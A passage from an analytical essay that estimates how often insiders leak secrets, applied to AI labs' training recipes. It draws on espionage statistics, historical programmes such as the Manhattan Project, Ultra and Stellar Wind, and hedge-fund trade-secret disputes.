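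The philosopher M Dentith, whose critique Hagen develops, adds that the people who exposed these scandals were not conspirators. Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who revealed PRISM, had discovered the programme, and the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst reported malpractice in which he had taken no part. Hagen thinks Dentith goes slightly too far, because all three whistleblowers worked inside the institutions concerned. He concludes that the relevant number is the people in a position to find out, rather than the plotters or the whole workforce, and that this number is very hard to measure. For a training recipe, this favours counting everyone with access, because an engineer who can open the recipe but had nothing to do with it is in much the same position as Snowden.

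Robbins also finds the estimated rate absurdly low because people gossip constantly, but Grimes was estimating how often someone exposes a conspiracy, which is far rarer. The more serious problem with applying Grimes's rate to a lab is that people expose scandals partly because they think the conduct is wrong, and few employees would feel a moral duty to reveal a data mixture. A rival might pay for it, though, and the lab might never find out about the leak. Grimes's formula is useful for a lab, but his rates are not good evidence of how often its employees would leak.

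### Espionage by Americans with security clearances

The American government's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has a much larger sample, a database of American spies that it has kept for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) analyses the 209 people then in the database. Most had tried to pass national secrets to a foreign government, and the rest include leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export controls. At least 138 of the 209 held a security clearance when they began.

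Calculating a leak rate also requires the number of people who could have leaked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* reports that 4.9 million people held clearances in October 2012, but notes that this was only the third official count ever made. The Federation's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* reports that the total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4.25 million in 2015. Nobody has a complete series going back to 1990, so four million is a reasonable round figure for the period.

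Herbig's tables show 37 people with clearances who began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 1.4 a year. Among four million clearance holders, that is 0.36 per million per year, less than a tenth of Grimes's lowest rate. At that rate, the chance that anyone in a group of 2,000 would start spying within five years is 0.4%.

Counting only people with access to secrets makes little difference to the rate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* separates people who are "in access" from those who are only eligible. ClearanceJobs (2021), a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports totals of 2.9 million in access and 4.2 million eligible. Using the smaller number raises the rate to about 0.5 per million.

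But the rate differs greatly between levels of clearance. Twenty-six of the 37 held Top Secret clearances, and 11 held the lower Secret clearance. About 1.36 million people had Top Secret clearances at the start of the 2016 fiscal year, roughly a third of all clearance holders. If that share held throughout the period, people with Top Secret clearances began spying about five times as often as other cleared people. Foreign services presumably pursue people with the best secrets, and investigators probably watch those people more closely, which would also raise the number caught. A frontier lab's researchers probably resemble the Top Secret group more than the average clearance holder.

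Leaks to the press are much more common than espionage. Agencies that suspect a criminal disclosure of classified information can refer it to the Justice Department, and they made an average of 39 such referrals a year from 2009 to 2016, then 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018 (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). Each referral corresponds roughly to one leak, so the rate was about nine per million cleared people a year in the earlier period and about 30 per million in 2017. The true rate must be higher, because agencies don't notice or report every leak.

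Government rates may also understate the danger to a lab. Almost everyone the government convicts of espionage goes to prison; only 4% of Herbig's most recent group received no prison sentence. But an AI researcher can legally take a job with a competitor and bring along whatever she remembers. If she uses one of her old employer's techniques there, that is a leak as far as the lab is concerned, but it would never appear in a database of spies.

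### Yearly rates and the share compromised at one time

Dean's forecast assumes that about 0.5% of privileged-access employees at the leading American company are initially compromised, rising to a peak of 1% in 2026. He considers the starting figure roughly consistent with the number of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. Both percentages measure the share of employees who are passing secrets at one moment, whereas the leak formula uses the share who begin in a year.

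If people begin spying at a steady rate, the share of employees spying at any time equals the share who start each year multiplied by the average number of years they continue. Of the 48 spies in Herbig's most recent group who passed information, 14 lasted less than a year, 22 lasted between one and five years, and 12 lasted longer. If those 12 averaged ten years, the average for all 48 was about four. Dean's 0.5% would then mean that about 0.125% of employees start spying each year, or 1,250 per million.

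That is about 3,500 times the rate for known spies with clearances. If 0.5% of the four million cleared Americans were compromised, 20,000 of them would be active spies, which nobody believes. Dean's assumption can still be reasonable for a lab, because he is concerned with a small group whose work a foreign state wants very badly, and most cleared Americans have nothing worth a foreign service's trouble. But the gap means that his figure depends heavily on the comparison with one wartime project.

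The distinction also affects the arithmetic. If a share *s* of employees is compromised at a given time, the chance that a group of *N* includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, which doesn't depend on the number of years. For 1,000 employees and a share of 0.5%, the chance is over 99%. Someone who mistook the 0.5% for a yearly rate would expect 25 new spies over five years, while Dean's assumption implies five at the start and about six more over that period.

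### Spies whom nobody has caught

Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly cases that the authorities have not made public, and more that nobody has uncovered. Some take decades to emerge. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she later worked for several American government agencies. The FBI learned about her in 2002, prosecutors indicted her in 2004, and the public heard of the case only in 2013. Until then, any count based on published sources would have missed her.

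This delay also casts doubt on an apparent decline in long spying careers. The proportion of known spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% among those who began before 1980 to 18% among those who began after 1989. Herbig calls this heartening for counterespionage, but the database ends in 2015, so it could not record a five-year career for anyone who began spying in 2012. Some of the most successful recent spies are probably missing from it because nobody has caught them yet.

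Counting undetected spies could raise the rate a great deal and still leave it far below one per thousand. If the authorities catch one spy in ten, the rate for cleared Americans is 3.6 per million, close to Grimes's lowest estimate. The rate would reach one per thousand only if the authorities caught one spy in about 2,800 and some 4,000 cleared people began spying every year.

A lab's rate could be much higher than the government average if foreign services concentrate on a few people. Suppose, for illustration, that only one cleared person in a hundred knows anything a foreign service would work hard to get, that all the spies come from this group, and that the authorities catch one in ten. The rate within the group would then be about 360 per million. The table applies the rates to two cases: 2,000 people who keep a secret for five years, and 350 people who keep a technique secret for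 one year.

| Basis for the rate | Leaks per million people per year | 2,000 people, five years | 350 people, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spies with clearances since 1990 | 0.36 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Grimes's lowest estimate | 4.09 | 4% | 0.1% |
| Leak referrals in 2017 | 30 | 26% | 1% |
| Grimes's highest estimate | 245 | 91% | 8% |
| Illustration for a heavily targeted group | 360 | 97% | 12% |
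| One per thousand | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 30% |
| Rate implied by Dean's 0.5% | 1,250 | Over 99.9% | 35% |

A leak rate below ten per million looks too low for a frontier lab, since foreign states and competitors both want its secrets and it has fewer ways to deter leaks than a government does. A rate in the hundreds per million, or somewhat above a thousand, seems more plausible, though nobody has measured it. In that range, a lab with 2,000 knowledgeable people should expect someone to leak something within five years. But if 350 people knew a given technique, the lab would still have a better than even chance of keeping it secret for a year.

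### Whether people leak independently

All these calculations assume that people act independently and that their leak rate stays the same from year to year. Grimes explicitly describes leaks as independent events in a memoryless process in a 2021 follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

The government's leak referrals vary too much from year to year for chance alone to explain, if leakers act independently and at a constant rate. If such leaks averaged 39 a year, the number in nearly every year would fall between about 27 and 51. The Federation of American Scientists obtained figures showing 55 referrals in 2013 and 18 in 2015. The total was 120 in 2017 and stayed fairly high afterwards, with 71 referrals in 2019 and 55 in the first three quarters of 2020 (The Intercept, 2021).

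Something must have affected many people at once, possibly a shared grievance. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, published a commentary warning that officials appalled by a Trump presidency might leak to reporters or even turn to espionage. The rise in referrals fits that warning, but agencies may also have become more willing to report leaks. Technology can also change everyone's behaviour. An essay published by the CIA says that a 2003 article on the psychology of spies left out leaking because it was not a leading threat at the time. The essay attributes part of the change since then to the internet, mobile devices and social media.

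For a given average number of leaks, a shared cause can make it less likely that any leak occurs. Suppose a lab expects one leak on average over five years. If its employees leak independently, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Now suppose all the risk comes from a single possible crisis, such as a bitter dispute over the company's direction, which has a one-in-ten chance of happening and would lead to ten leaks on average. The expected number is still one, but the chance of any leak is only about 10%. The shared cause therefore weakens the argument that someone must talk, though it makes the outcome worse if anyone does. It also makes a clean record less reassuring, because a lab that has had no leaks may not have had its crisis yet.

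Recruiters create another kind of dependence, because when one person decides to spy, their friends and family become much more likely to do so. Velazquez befriended Ana Montes at graduate school and recruited her to spy for Cuba. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top Cuba analyst and spied for 17 years. Of the 87 people in Herbig's data who were recruited by someone else, 30 were recruited by friends or family. Another 21 had no clearance but worked with an accomplice who had one. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, spied for Cuba for 30 years with her husband Kendall, a State Department analyst.

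A foreign intelligence service can also approach many employees of the same lab. If it approaches 20 people and each has a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 64%, whether 500 or 2,000 employees know the recipe. The larger group gives the service more people to choose from, including more with debts or divided loyalties, but the risk depends mostly on how many approaches the service can make. One employee who reports an approach can alert the lab and end the whole campaign, so the combined risk is lower than it would be if the approaches were independent.

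The formula works well even when people differ in their willingness to leak, because at low rates the total depends almost entirely on the average. But it doesn't include how much each person knows and could give away. Wilder (2017), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, quotes a spy who was shocked at how quickly the KGB rounded up the agents he had named. A hundred leaks from junior staff might not have done as much damage as that one well-placed man did.

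If one person in a thousand leaks each year, a group of 350 who each have working knowledge of at least one technique in the recipe has a 30% chance of a leak within a year, but most of them could give away only a technique or two. If 25 people have command of the whole recipe, the chance of a leak from that group is 2.5%. It rises to about 12% if foreign services pursue those people harder and they leak five times as often, as the Top Secret group apparently did. But someone can copy files without understanding them. If 1,100 people can open large parts of the recipe, the original rate gives a 67% chance that at least one of them passes on material within the year.

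## Government secrets: how many worked, how many knew, how long they held

Records of convicted spies and reported leaks show how often secrets escape from a whole government. A frontier lab is more like a single project with a few very valuable secrets, so five past projects are a closer comparison. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Ultra was the intelligence that Britain gained by reading German ciphers in the Second World War. The CIA sent a ship called the *Glomar Explorer* to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Stellar Wind was a surveillance programme that the NSA ran without court orders after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Biopreparat was an ostensibly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union.

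Some of these secrets lasted for decades among thousands of people, but they are limited evidence that a widely shared secret can be kept. Often only a small fraction of the people who worked on a secret understood it, and sometimes a foreign power had it while the public knew nothing. All five secrets eventually came out, so they can't show how long the best-kept ones last.

### The Manhattan Project's workforce

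President Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939 because, according to the Department of Energy (2010), he thought it too dangerous to let Hitler alone have atomic bombs. The army took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge that September. Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, used a once-secret personnel report to find that the Manhattan Project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944.

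Wellerstein estimates that the Manhattan Project had employed about 485,000 people by August 1945, nearly four times its peak workforce, though some may have been the same people hired twice. At Hanford in Washington State, where the project made plutonium, 20% of construction workers left each month, and three resigned for every one dismissed. Even allowing for repeat hires, hundreds of thousands of former workers were living all over the United States while the bomb was still secret.

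Most Manhattan Project workers knew too little to reveal much. Groves's rule was that people should know everything they needed for their jobs and nothing more. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women kept the needles on control panels within set limits without knowing that the machines were separating uranium for a bomb. In Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein says that people at the other sites made plutonium without knowing why, but that the work was plainly about bombs at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

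Life magazine guessed in August 1945 that a few dozen people had known the full meaning of the Manhattan Project and that about a thousand more had known it involved atoms. That guess is probably too low, since physicists at Chicago, Berkeley and Los Alamos could all work out what they were doing. But even if 2,500 people knew, they would have been only 2% of the peak workforce.

The public learned of the project on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how astonished Americans were that their government had secretly built something as large as the car industry. Six days later the government published the Smyth Report, an official account that explained the general science but not how to build a bomb.

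### Open discussion at Los Alamos

Groves wanted the same compartments inside Los Alamos. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, and several of the physicists he was recruiting objected that people who couldn't discuss the whole problem would take longer to solve it. Groves relented and exempted the scientists, who wore white badges that admitted them to any technical discussion and shared their progress at a weekly colloquium. The exemption covered around a hundred scientists when the laboratory opened in the spring of 1943 and, at a rough estimate, several hundred by 1945. Machinists, technicians and clerks wore badges of other colours and were supposed to learn only what their jobs required.

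In return, Groves tightened security around Los Alamos, which became a single large compartment with few controls inside. The laboratory stood on a remote mesa behind fences and army guards. Censors read the mail, and scientists needed permission to travel or to exchange results with the project's other sites.

The leading AI labs, like Los Alamos, prefer open discussion among researchers. About 350 people at Anthropic may have working knowledge of an important technique, which is close to the number of scientists who had white badges at Los Alamos. But those scientists lived on a guarded site, while a lab's researchers go home to San Francisco every evening.

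### Four spies at Los Alamos

Controls at the edge of the laboratory could not stop people who belonged inside it. Historians know of four members of Los Alamos who gave information to the Soviet Union:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British mission in August 1944, had been spying since 1941. He worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives, and gave his courier a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945.
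- Theodore Hall, a physicist, arrived in January 1944 at the age of 18. He offered his help to Soviet agents in New York that October.
- David Greenglass, an army machinist, made moulds for the explosives. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him in November 1944 through Greenglass's wife, Ruth.
- Oscar Seborer, an army engineer, arrived around the end of 1944 and worked on the bomb's firing circuits. The public first heard of him in 2019, when the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes pieced his case together from FBI files.

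Groves's compartments limited what Greenglass could give away. He testified that he first learned he was working on an atomic bomb from his wife, who had heard it from Rosenberg, so Soviet intelligence knew more about the purpose of his job than he did. Greenglass could sketch the moulds he worked on and repeat what he had overheard, but Fuchs understood how the bomb worked and could write it all down. Fuchs and Hall, the two spies who understood the most, were scientists, so the exception that Oppenheimer won allowed them to take part in the open discussions.

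By the end of the war, three of the four were soldiers. The fourth, Fuchs, belonged to the British mission, and the Americans had relied on Britain to vet him. A count of the laboratory's civilian employees would have missed all four, just as a count of an AI lab's employees misses its contractors, partners and visiting evaluators.

American security officers caught none of them during the war. Codebreakers working on old Soviet cables identified Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. Greenglass confessed that June. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, and his name became public only in the 1990s.

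### Testing Dean's figure of 0.5%

Dean compares his starting figure of 0.5% with the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's thousand most important people. Nobody has ranked those people, so the share depends on which spies are counted among the thousand.

| Spies counted | Number | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four at Los Alamos | 4 | About 3,000 people at the laboratory in 1945 | 0.13% |
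| Fuchs and Hall | 2 | Top 1,000 on the project | 0.2% |
| The four at Los Alamos | 4 | Top 1,000 on the project | 0.4% |
| The four, plus three known spies elsewhere | 7 | Top 1,000 on the project | 0.7% |

Fuchs certainly belongs in the top thousand, and Hall probably does. Greenglass hardly qualifies by importance, but he might by access, which is the basis of Dean's definition of a privileged-access employee. The three others are George Koval, who monitored radiation at Oak Ridge and at a plant in Ohio; Russell McNutt, an engineer who worked on the design of a uranium plant; and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the allied Canadian project. Counting all seven probably overstates how many belong in the top thousand.

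Dean's 0.5% lies towards the upper end of this range. The figure is fair if one counts people with important access, but more than double the true share if one counts only the leading scientists. The numbers are so small that one more discovery like Seborer's would noticeably raise the share.

The Los Alamos cases also give a yearly rate of new spies. Fuchs was already a spy when he arrived, but Hall and Greenglass started while they worked there. Seborer may have too, though his starting date is unclear; counting him makes three. Wellerstein's figures show at most a couple of thousand contractor employees at Los Alamos and its related sites, and soldiers with technical training may have added another thousand. If the total rose steadily from almost nothing in April 1943 to 3,000 in August 1945, they worked about 3,500 person-years. Three new spies in that time is about 860 per million people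 per year.

With only three cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 180 to 2,500 per million. That range includes the 1,250 per million implied by Dean's assumption, and even its low end is about 500 times the 0.36 per million for known spies with American security clearances. Los Alamos is a biased choice in one respect, since historians study it partly because of its spies. But it also resembles the situation Dean expects at a leading lab, where a small group does work that a capable foreign service wants more than almost anything else. At 860 per million, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of 350 people with working knowledge of a technique would become a spy within a year.

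The estimated rate of spying depends far more on which group is counted than on any refinement of the arithmetic. The seven known spies among all 485,000 workers come to 14 per million for the entire war. Grimes's method of counting whole workforces would have made the bomb project look much safer than its core was.

### Cover stories for the workforce

The Soviet Union founded Biopreparat in 1973, a year after signing the treaty that banned biological weapons. *Biological Weapons*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts the programme's size at 25,000 to 32,000 people, including those at military laboratories. Another FAS page cites estimates of more than 40,000, of whom 9,000 were scientists.

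A book presentation from CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes how the organisation misled its own staff with cover stories called legends. Most staff heard the open legend, that their institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. Some had clearance for a closed legend, that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only holders of an "F clearance" officially knew the purpose was to make weapons. At Vector, the main institute for viruses, 30 of the 4,200 staff (0.7%) had that clearance.

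These figures cover the people who had permission to know, but many others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, said that only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) reports that Biopreparat scientists also picked up information from military colleagues, who let it slip while working or relaxing together. In 1990, when an official brought Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov the programme's written reply to British and American accusations, Karpov said he knew that none of the reply was true.

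A compartment can protect the details of a secret long after the main idea has got out. Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme since 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. They didn't know its scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. According to FAS, he revealed that it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Three years later Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, fled to the United States. In *Biohazard*, he writes that after 17 years inside the organisation he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the work.

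The programme's scale had stayed hidden for about 16 years. Thousands of junior staff could have told the West that something was wrong, but it took a director to describe a large part of the programme.

The *Glomar Explorer* had one cover story for everybody. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the owner of a deep-sea mining ship. This let a Pennsylvania shipyard build the vessel in full view. In August 1974 the ship lowered a huge claw three miles to the wreck in the North Pacific. Invention & Technology's *Top Secret* recounts that Soviet ships watched closely without realising what it was doing.

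*The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett, 2024) gives no headcount for the project, but the CIA later acknowledged having some 128,000 documents about it, which suggests a large staff. An American diplomat recalls, in an oral history published by ADST (2016), that the organisers planned to clear only one or two people at the State Department, apart from those who processed the papers. He then persuaded his superiors to get far more people cleared for some of these programmes, because the department needed more people who could judge them.

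The secret got out through a burglary in June 1974, shortly before the ship sailed, when someone broke into an office owned by Hughes and a document describing the mission went missing. Bennett traces the first newspaper report, on 7 February 1975, to stories circulating among police in Los Angeles. President Ford had approved a second attempt to recover the submarine the day before that report. More detailed reports followed in March, despite the CIA director's efforts to stop them, and Ford cancelled the mission in June.

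The CIA had kept the operation secret for five and a half years after taking charge. That was long enough for the first attempt, which recovered part of the submarine, but not for the second. The leak also shows that counting the people who know a secret doesn't capture all of the risk, since a burglar could steal the written plan without help from any of them.

### Secrets that thousands understood

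Ultra is a better test of whether many people can knowingly keep a secret. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and its outstations at the peak in early 1945. Their superiors divided the work so that many did only one task, such as running the machines that searched for the daily settings of Enigma, the main German cipher machine. Most could still tell that they were working on enemy ciphers. Several thousand people probably knew enough to ruin the enterprise, because Germany might have replaced Enigma if it had learned merely that Britain was reading it.

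Germany never learned for certain that Enigma had been broken and used it until the end of the war. German forces captured Polish and French officers who knew, but did not get the secret from them. The British public heard about it in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. Some veterans had kept the secret even from their husbands or wives for nearly thirty years, which Brian Keeley would not have expected.

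Ultra depended on every one of those people keeping quiet about the basic fact that the Allies were reading enemy ciphers. An AI lab has an easier task in this respect, because its use of methods such as reinforcement learning is already public.

Of the five programmes, Stellar Wind has the most exact count of people who knew. A classified draft report by the NSA Inspector General, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, lists 3,033 people cleared for it between October 2001 and January 2007. The NSA had 1,936 of them, the FBI 467 and the CIA 460. The other 170 included 64 people at the Justice Department, 60 in Congress and 14 at the special court that approves intelligence surveillance.

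More than 190 people had clearance within 30 days and more than 500 by June 2002, and the total then rose about sixfold in under five years. The list grew this quickly despite rules that look strict on paper. Until May 2005, one level of clearance covered only the programme's existence and another covered its targets. Security staff reviewed the lists every quarter, and anyone who changed jobs had to justify access again.

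The White House controlled the legal papers even more tightly. Most of the NSA staff who ran the programme, including the official who approved targets, could not read the president's authorisation. The NSA Inspector General names this as a main cause of two early violations of the authorisation's terms. John Yoo, who wrote the first legal opinions supporting the programme, was one of only three people at the Justice Department with access to it during his time there, according to a joint report by the Inspectors General (2009) of five government bodies. His supervisor did not have access. WBUR (2009) reports that David Addington, an aide to the vice-president, could personally decide who in the administration learned of the programme. Many CIA officers told the Inspectors General that too few of their working-level colleagues had clearance to make full use of the results.

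The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, a little over four years after it began. The newspaper had held the story for a year at the government's request, and said it had spoken to nearly a dozen current and former officials. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who later admitted contacting its reporters, had never had clearance for the programme. He had noticed that some surveillance applications followed an unusual route and concluded that someone was hiding something.

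Stellar Wind also allows a rough estimate of the leak rate. If the number of people cleared rose steadily from 500 in June 2002 to 3,033 in January 2007, they had held the secret for a total of about 5,300 person-years when the story was published. One cleared source would mean about 190 leaks per million people per year, and ten would mean about 1,900. These figures are probably high for secret programmes in general, because Stellar Wind became famous by leaking. They cover much the same range as the Los Alamos estimate, although the Los Alamos leaks went to a foreign power rather than to reporters.

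### Kept from the public, known to a foreign power

The United States kept its atomic bomb project secret from the public for three years but barely kept it secret from the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1941, a year before Groves took over the American project, Soviet intelligence learned that Britain was studying an atomic bomb. It received details of the implosion design within months of Los Alamos making that design its main task. Americans outside the project were astonished when they heard about it in August 1945.

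The same was true of Ultra. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 and smuggled out deciphered German messages. Britain had not told the Soviet Union, its ally, how it obtained such intelligence, but the Soviets knew anyway. They had no reason to tell Germany, so the secret held despite the leak. According to CISSM, Western governments confronted Moscow privately about Biopreparat in 1990 and preferred to avoid public discussion. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme publicly in 1992.

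A spy's employer usually wants to conceal the leak for as long as possible, so the most harmful disclosures may never make the news. The absence of press reports about a lab's data mixture is therefore only weak evidence that no competitor or foreign intelligence service has it. Whistleblowers, by contrast, want the public to know, so officials running a programme like Stellar Wind will almost certainly notice their disclosures.

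### War, law and shared purpose

Wartime conditions helped protect the Manhattan Project. In 1943 the government asked editors not to mention atomic research. When the Cleveland Press described a mysterious New Mexico town run by Oppenheimer in March 1944, other newspapers did not pursue the story. Wellerstein notes that the project turned away a huge number of applicants for Oak Ridge and Hanford, and that young scientists at Los Alamos needed deferments to stay out of the army. A physicist who resigned might have been drafted, and no company was building a bomb that could have hired him for what he knew.

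The law reinforced this. American spies faced prison or, in wartime, execution. Everyone at Bletchley Park signed the Official Secrets Act, which bound them for life. Fuchs served nine years in prison and Greenglass nearly ten, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953. A Soviet scientist who thought of defecting had to consider what would happen to any family he left behind.

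Most people on the bomb project also believed in it. Recollections at the Nuclear Museum describe a constant fear that Germany was ahead, especially among refugees from Europe. But a shared purpose can weaken as circumstances change. In late 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not close to a bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience, though he kept its secrets. That same autumn, Hall decided that an American monopoly would be dangerous and began to give the project's secrets away. He and Fuchs acted mainly from political conviction, which neither pay nor punishment was likely to change.

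Anyone who leaked Stellar Wind risked prosecution, but many of the people who knew about the programme doubted that it was legal. The NSA's inspector general told investigators that he found it strange to carry out a programme that raised obvious legal questions without seeing the reasoning behind it. Stellar Wind reached the press in about four years, while Ultra, whose staff had no such doubts, took more than thirty. The comparison suggests that a programme's purpose affects how long it stays secret, but it can't isolate that effect, because Ultra also had a wartime press, a more deferential culture and a story that embarrassed nobody.

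### How an AI lab differs

A frontier lab resembles Los Alamos in the size of its core group, the freedom of discussion within it and the value of its work to foreign states. It differs from the Manhattan Project as a whole, in which perhaps one worker in fifty understood the purpose. At Anthropic, an estimated 1,100 of 5,300 employees, or about one in five, can open large parts of the recipe. A lab also can't mislead its researchers about what they are working on, since everyone there knows the company trains language models.

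The most important difference is that a lab's employees can resign and join a rival. A Los Alamos scientist who gave the bomb design to anyone else committed a serious crime, but an AI researcher can openly accept a competitor's offer, often for more money. A rival lab therefore only has to find people willing to change jobs, whereas the Soviet Union had to find people willing to betray their country. Dean says that the ability to reproduce secrets from memory matters for this kind of poaching as well as for espionage.

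AI labs also have weaker legal protection for their secrets. Since 1946, American law has restricted information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. No comparable law covers methods of training AI models, and most of the labs' work is not classified. Trade-secret law makes it a crime to steal a company's confidential files, with heavier penalties if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. But it lets employees use their general skill and experience in a new job, and it can be hard to say whether a remembered way of filtering data is a trade secret or part of that general skill. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, courts refuse to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor.

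Loyalty is harder to compare. Many researchers care deeply about their lab's mission, and some think it would be disastrous if the wrong company won. But a rival lab is often a few streets away and staffed by former colleagues, so moving there may not feel like a betrayal. Labs also lack the fences, censors and travel rules that Los Alamos had. Dean thought in 2025 that even an amateur might get important insights from a leading American lab, for instance by paying an office cleaner a $5,000 bribe.

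For these reasons, the Los Alamos rate of 860 per million may be a reasonable guide to spying at a lab, but it is far too low as an estimate of all disclosures. If 15% of the people with working knowledge left each year, and one in ten of them used an old employer's technique at a rival, there would be 15,000 disclosures per million people per year, about 17 times the Los Alamos rate. Both percentages are illustrative, but job changes would still cause more disclosures than spying if the resulting rate were several times lower.

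A lab's one advantage over the government programmes is that it may need to keep a training method secret for only a year before the method is obsolete, whereas Ultra was worth protecting for the whole war. The shorter period helps most against slow leaks and defectors who come forward after a decade. It would have helped much less against Hall, who approached Soviet agents nine months after he reached Los Alamos.

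| Programme | Total staff | People who understood the central secret | How long it held | Who learned it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at peak; about 485,000 by August 1945 | Perhaps 1,000–2,500, including several hundred scientists at Los Alamos | Three years from the public; a few months from the Soviet Union for the implosion design | Soviet intelligence, from Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Seborer and others |
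| Ultra | About 9,000 at peak | Probably several thousand | Five years from Germany, until the war ended; over 30 years from the public | Soviet intelligence, from Cairncross; the public, from Winterbotham's book |
| Glomar | Unknown, but large | Unknown; very few at the State Department | Five and a half years | The press, after a burglary and talk among police |
| Stellar Wind | 3,033 cleared by January 2007 | Fewer than 3,033, since some knew only that it existed | Four years | The New York Times, from nearly a dozen current and former officials |
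| Biopreparat and related laboratories | 25,000 to over 40,000 | Officially 30 of 4,200 at Vector; many more guessed | About 16 years for its scale | Britain and the United States, from Pasechnik and then Alibek |

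## Company secrets shared by hundreds: trading firms and chip makers

Companies are a closer match for an AI lab than governments, which could imprison people for giving secrets away or keep them behind a fence. Companies rely mostly on pay and contracts, and their employees can leave for a rival. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to buy and sell securities, as evidence that labs could protect their secrets much better. Several people told him that in an hour's conversation they could tell a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets and their profits. He thinks many important AI techniques could also be explained in an hour.

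He says trading-firm habits would help a lab resist ordinary commercial espionage, but that holding off a determined Chinese effort would take government help. His evidence is second-hand, and it is selective because a firm whose secrets had leaked would no longer have an advantage to boast about.

### Renaissance Technologies

Renaissance, a hedge fund firm that the mathematician James Simons founded on Long Island, is probably the best-known example. Its Medallion fund has long been open almost only to its own staff. The fund made about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). Renaissance has roughly 300 employees, about 90 with doctorates.

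Zuckerman describes a firm where researchers could read every line of the trading code on the internal network and try out changes to it, so compartments don't explain its success. Around a hundred people, nearly a third of the company, could see the equivalent of a lab's whole recipe. That is a larger share than at Anthropic, where probably one in five employees can open large parts of the recipe.

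Renaissance has been much stricter with outsiders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American market regulator, wanted to review the firm's software. Markets Media's *CFTC Eyes Renaissance Code* relays a report that Renaissance declined because the code might leak.

Renaissance's secrets may have got out anyway. *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), by Renaissance's law firm, Cravath, describes a lawsuit over two former employees. Renaissance alleged that they had used its algorithms to build an automated share-trading system for Millennium, a rival hedge fund. Millennium settled in 2007 for $20 million, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. Even if it was, Renaissance's Medallion fund kept its advantage. By Zuckerman's figures, the fund made 82% after fees in 2008, one of its best years.

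If an average of 100 researchers could read Renaissance's code over 30 years, two leaks in 3,000 person-years come to roughly 670 per million people per year. That is close to the 860 per million for spies at Los Alamos, and it includes only leaks that ended in a public lawsuit. On this evidence, Renaissance had few leaks mainly because it had few people, not because its researchers were unusually discreet. The firm remained profitable after the known leaks. At the same rate, a group of 350 would have about a 21% chance of at least one leak each year.

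### Jane Street's lawsuit against Millennium

Jane Street, a New York trading firm with thousands of employees, sued Millennium and two traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, in April 2024. The traders had resigned from Jane Street that February to join Millennium. Hedgeweek's *Jane Street and Millennium settle dispute over alleged trading strategy theft* reports that the disputed India options strategy had made about $1 billion in 2023.

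Jane Street said its profits had dropped by half and that only a competitor using the same strategy could have caused this. But Judge Paul Engelmayer refused to temporarily bar the defendants from using the strategy, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. The traders denied taking any secret. They said they had built the Indian business on experience and expertise, not hidden algorithms, and Millennium said it had traded in India for years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jane Street Avoids Disclosing Secrets to Millennium in Dispute*. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street-Millennium Trade Secrets Fight Ends in Settlement* (2024) reports that the parties settled that December on undisclosed terms.

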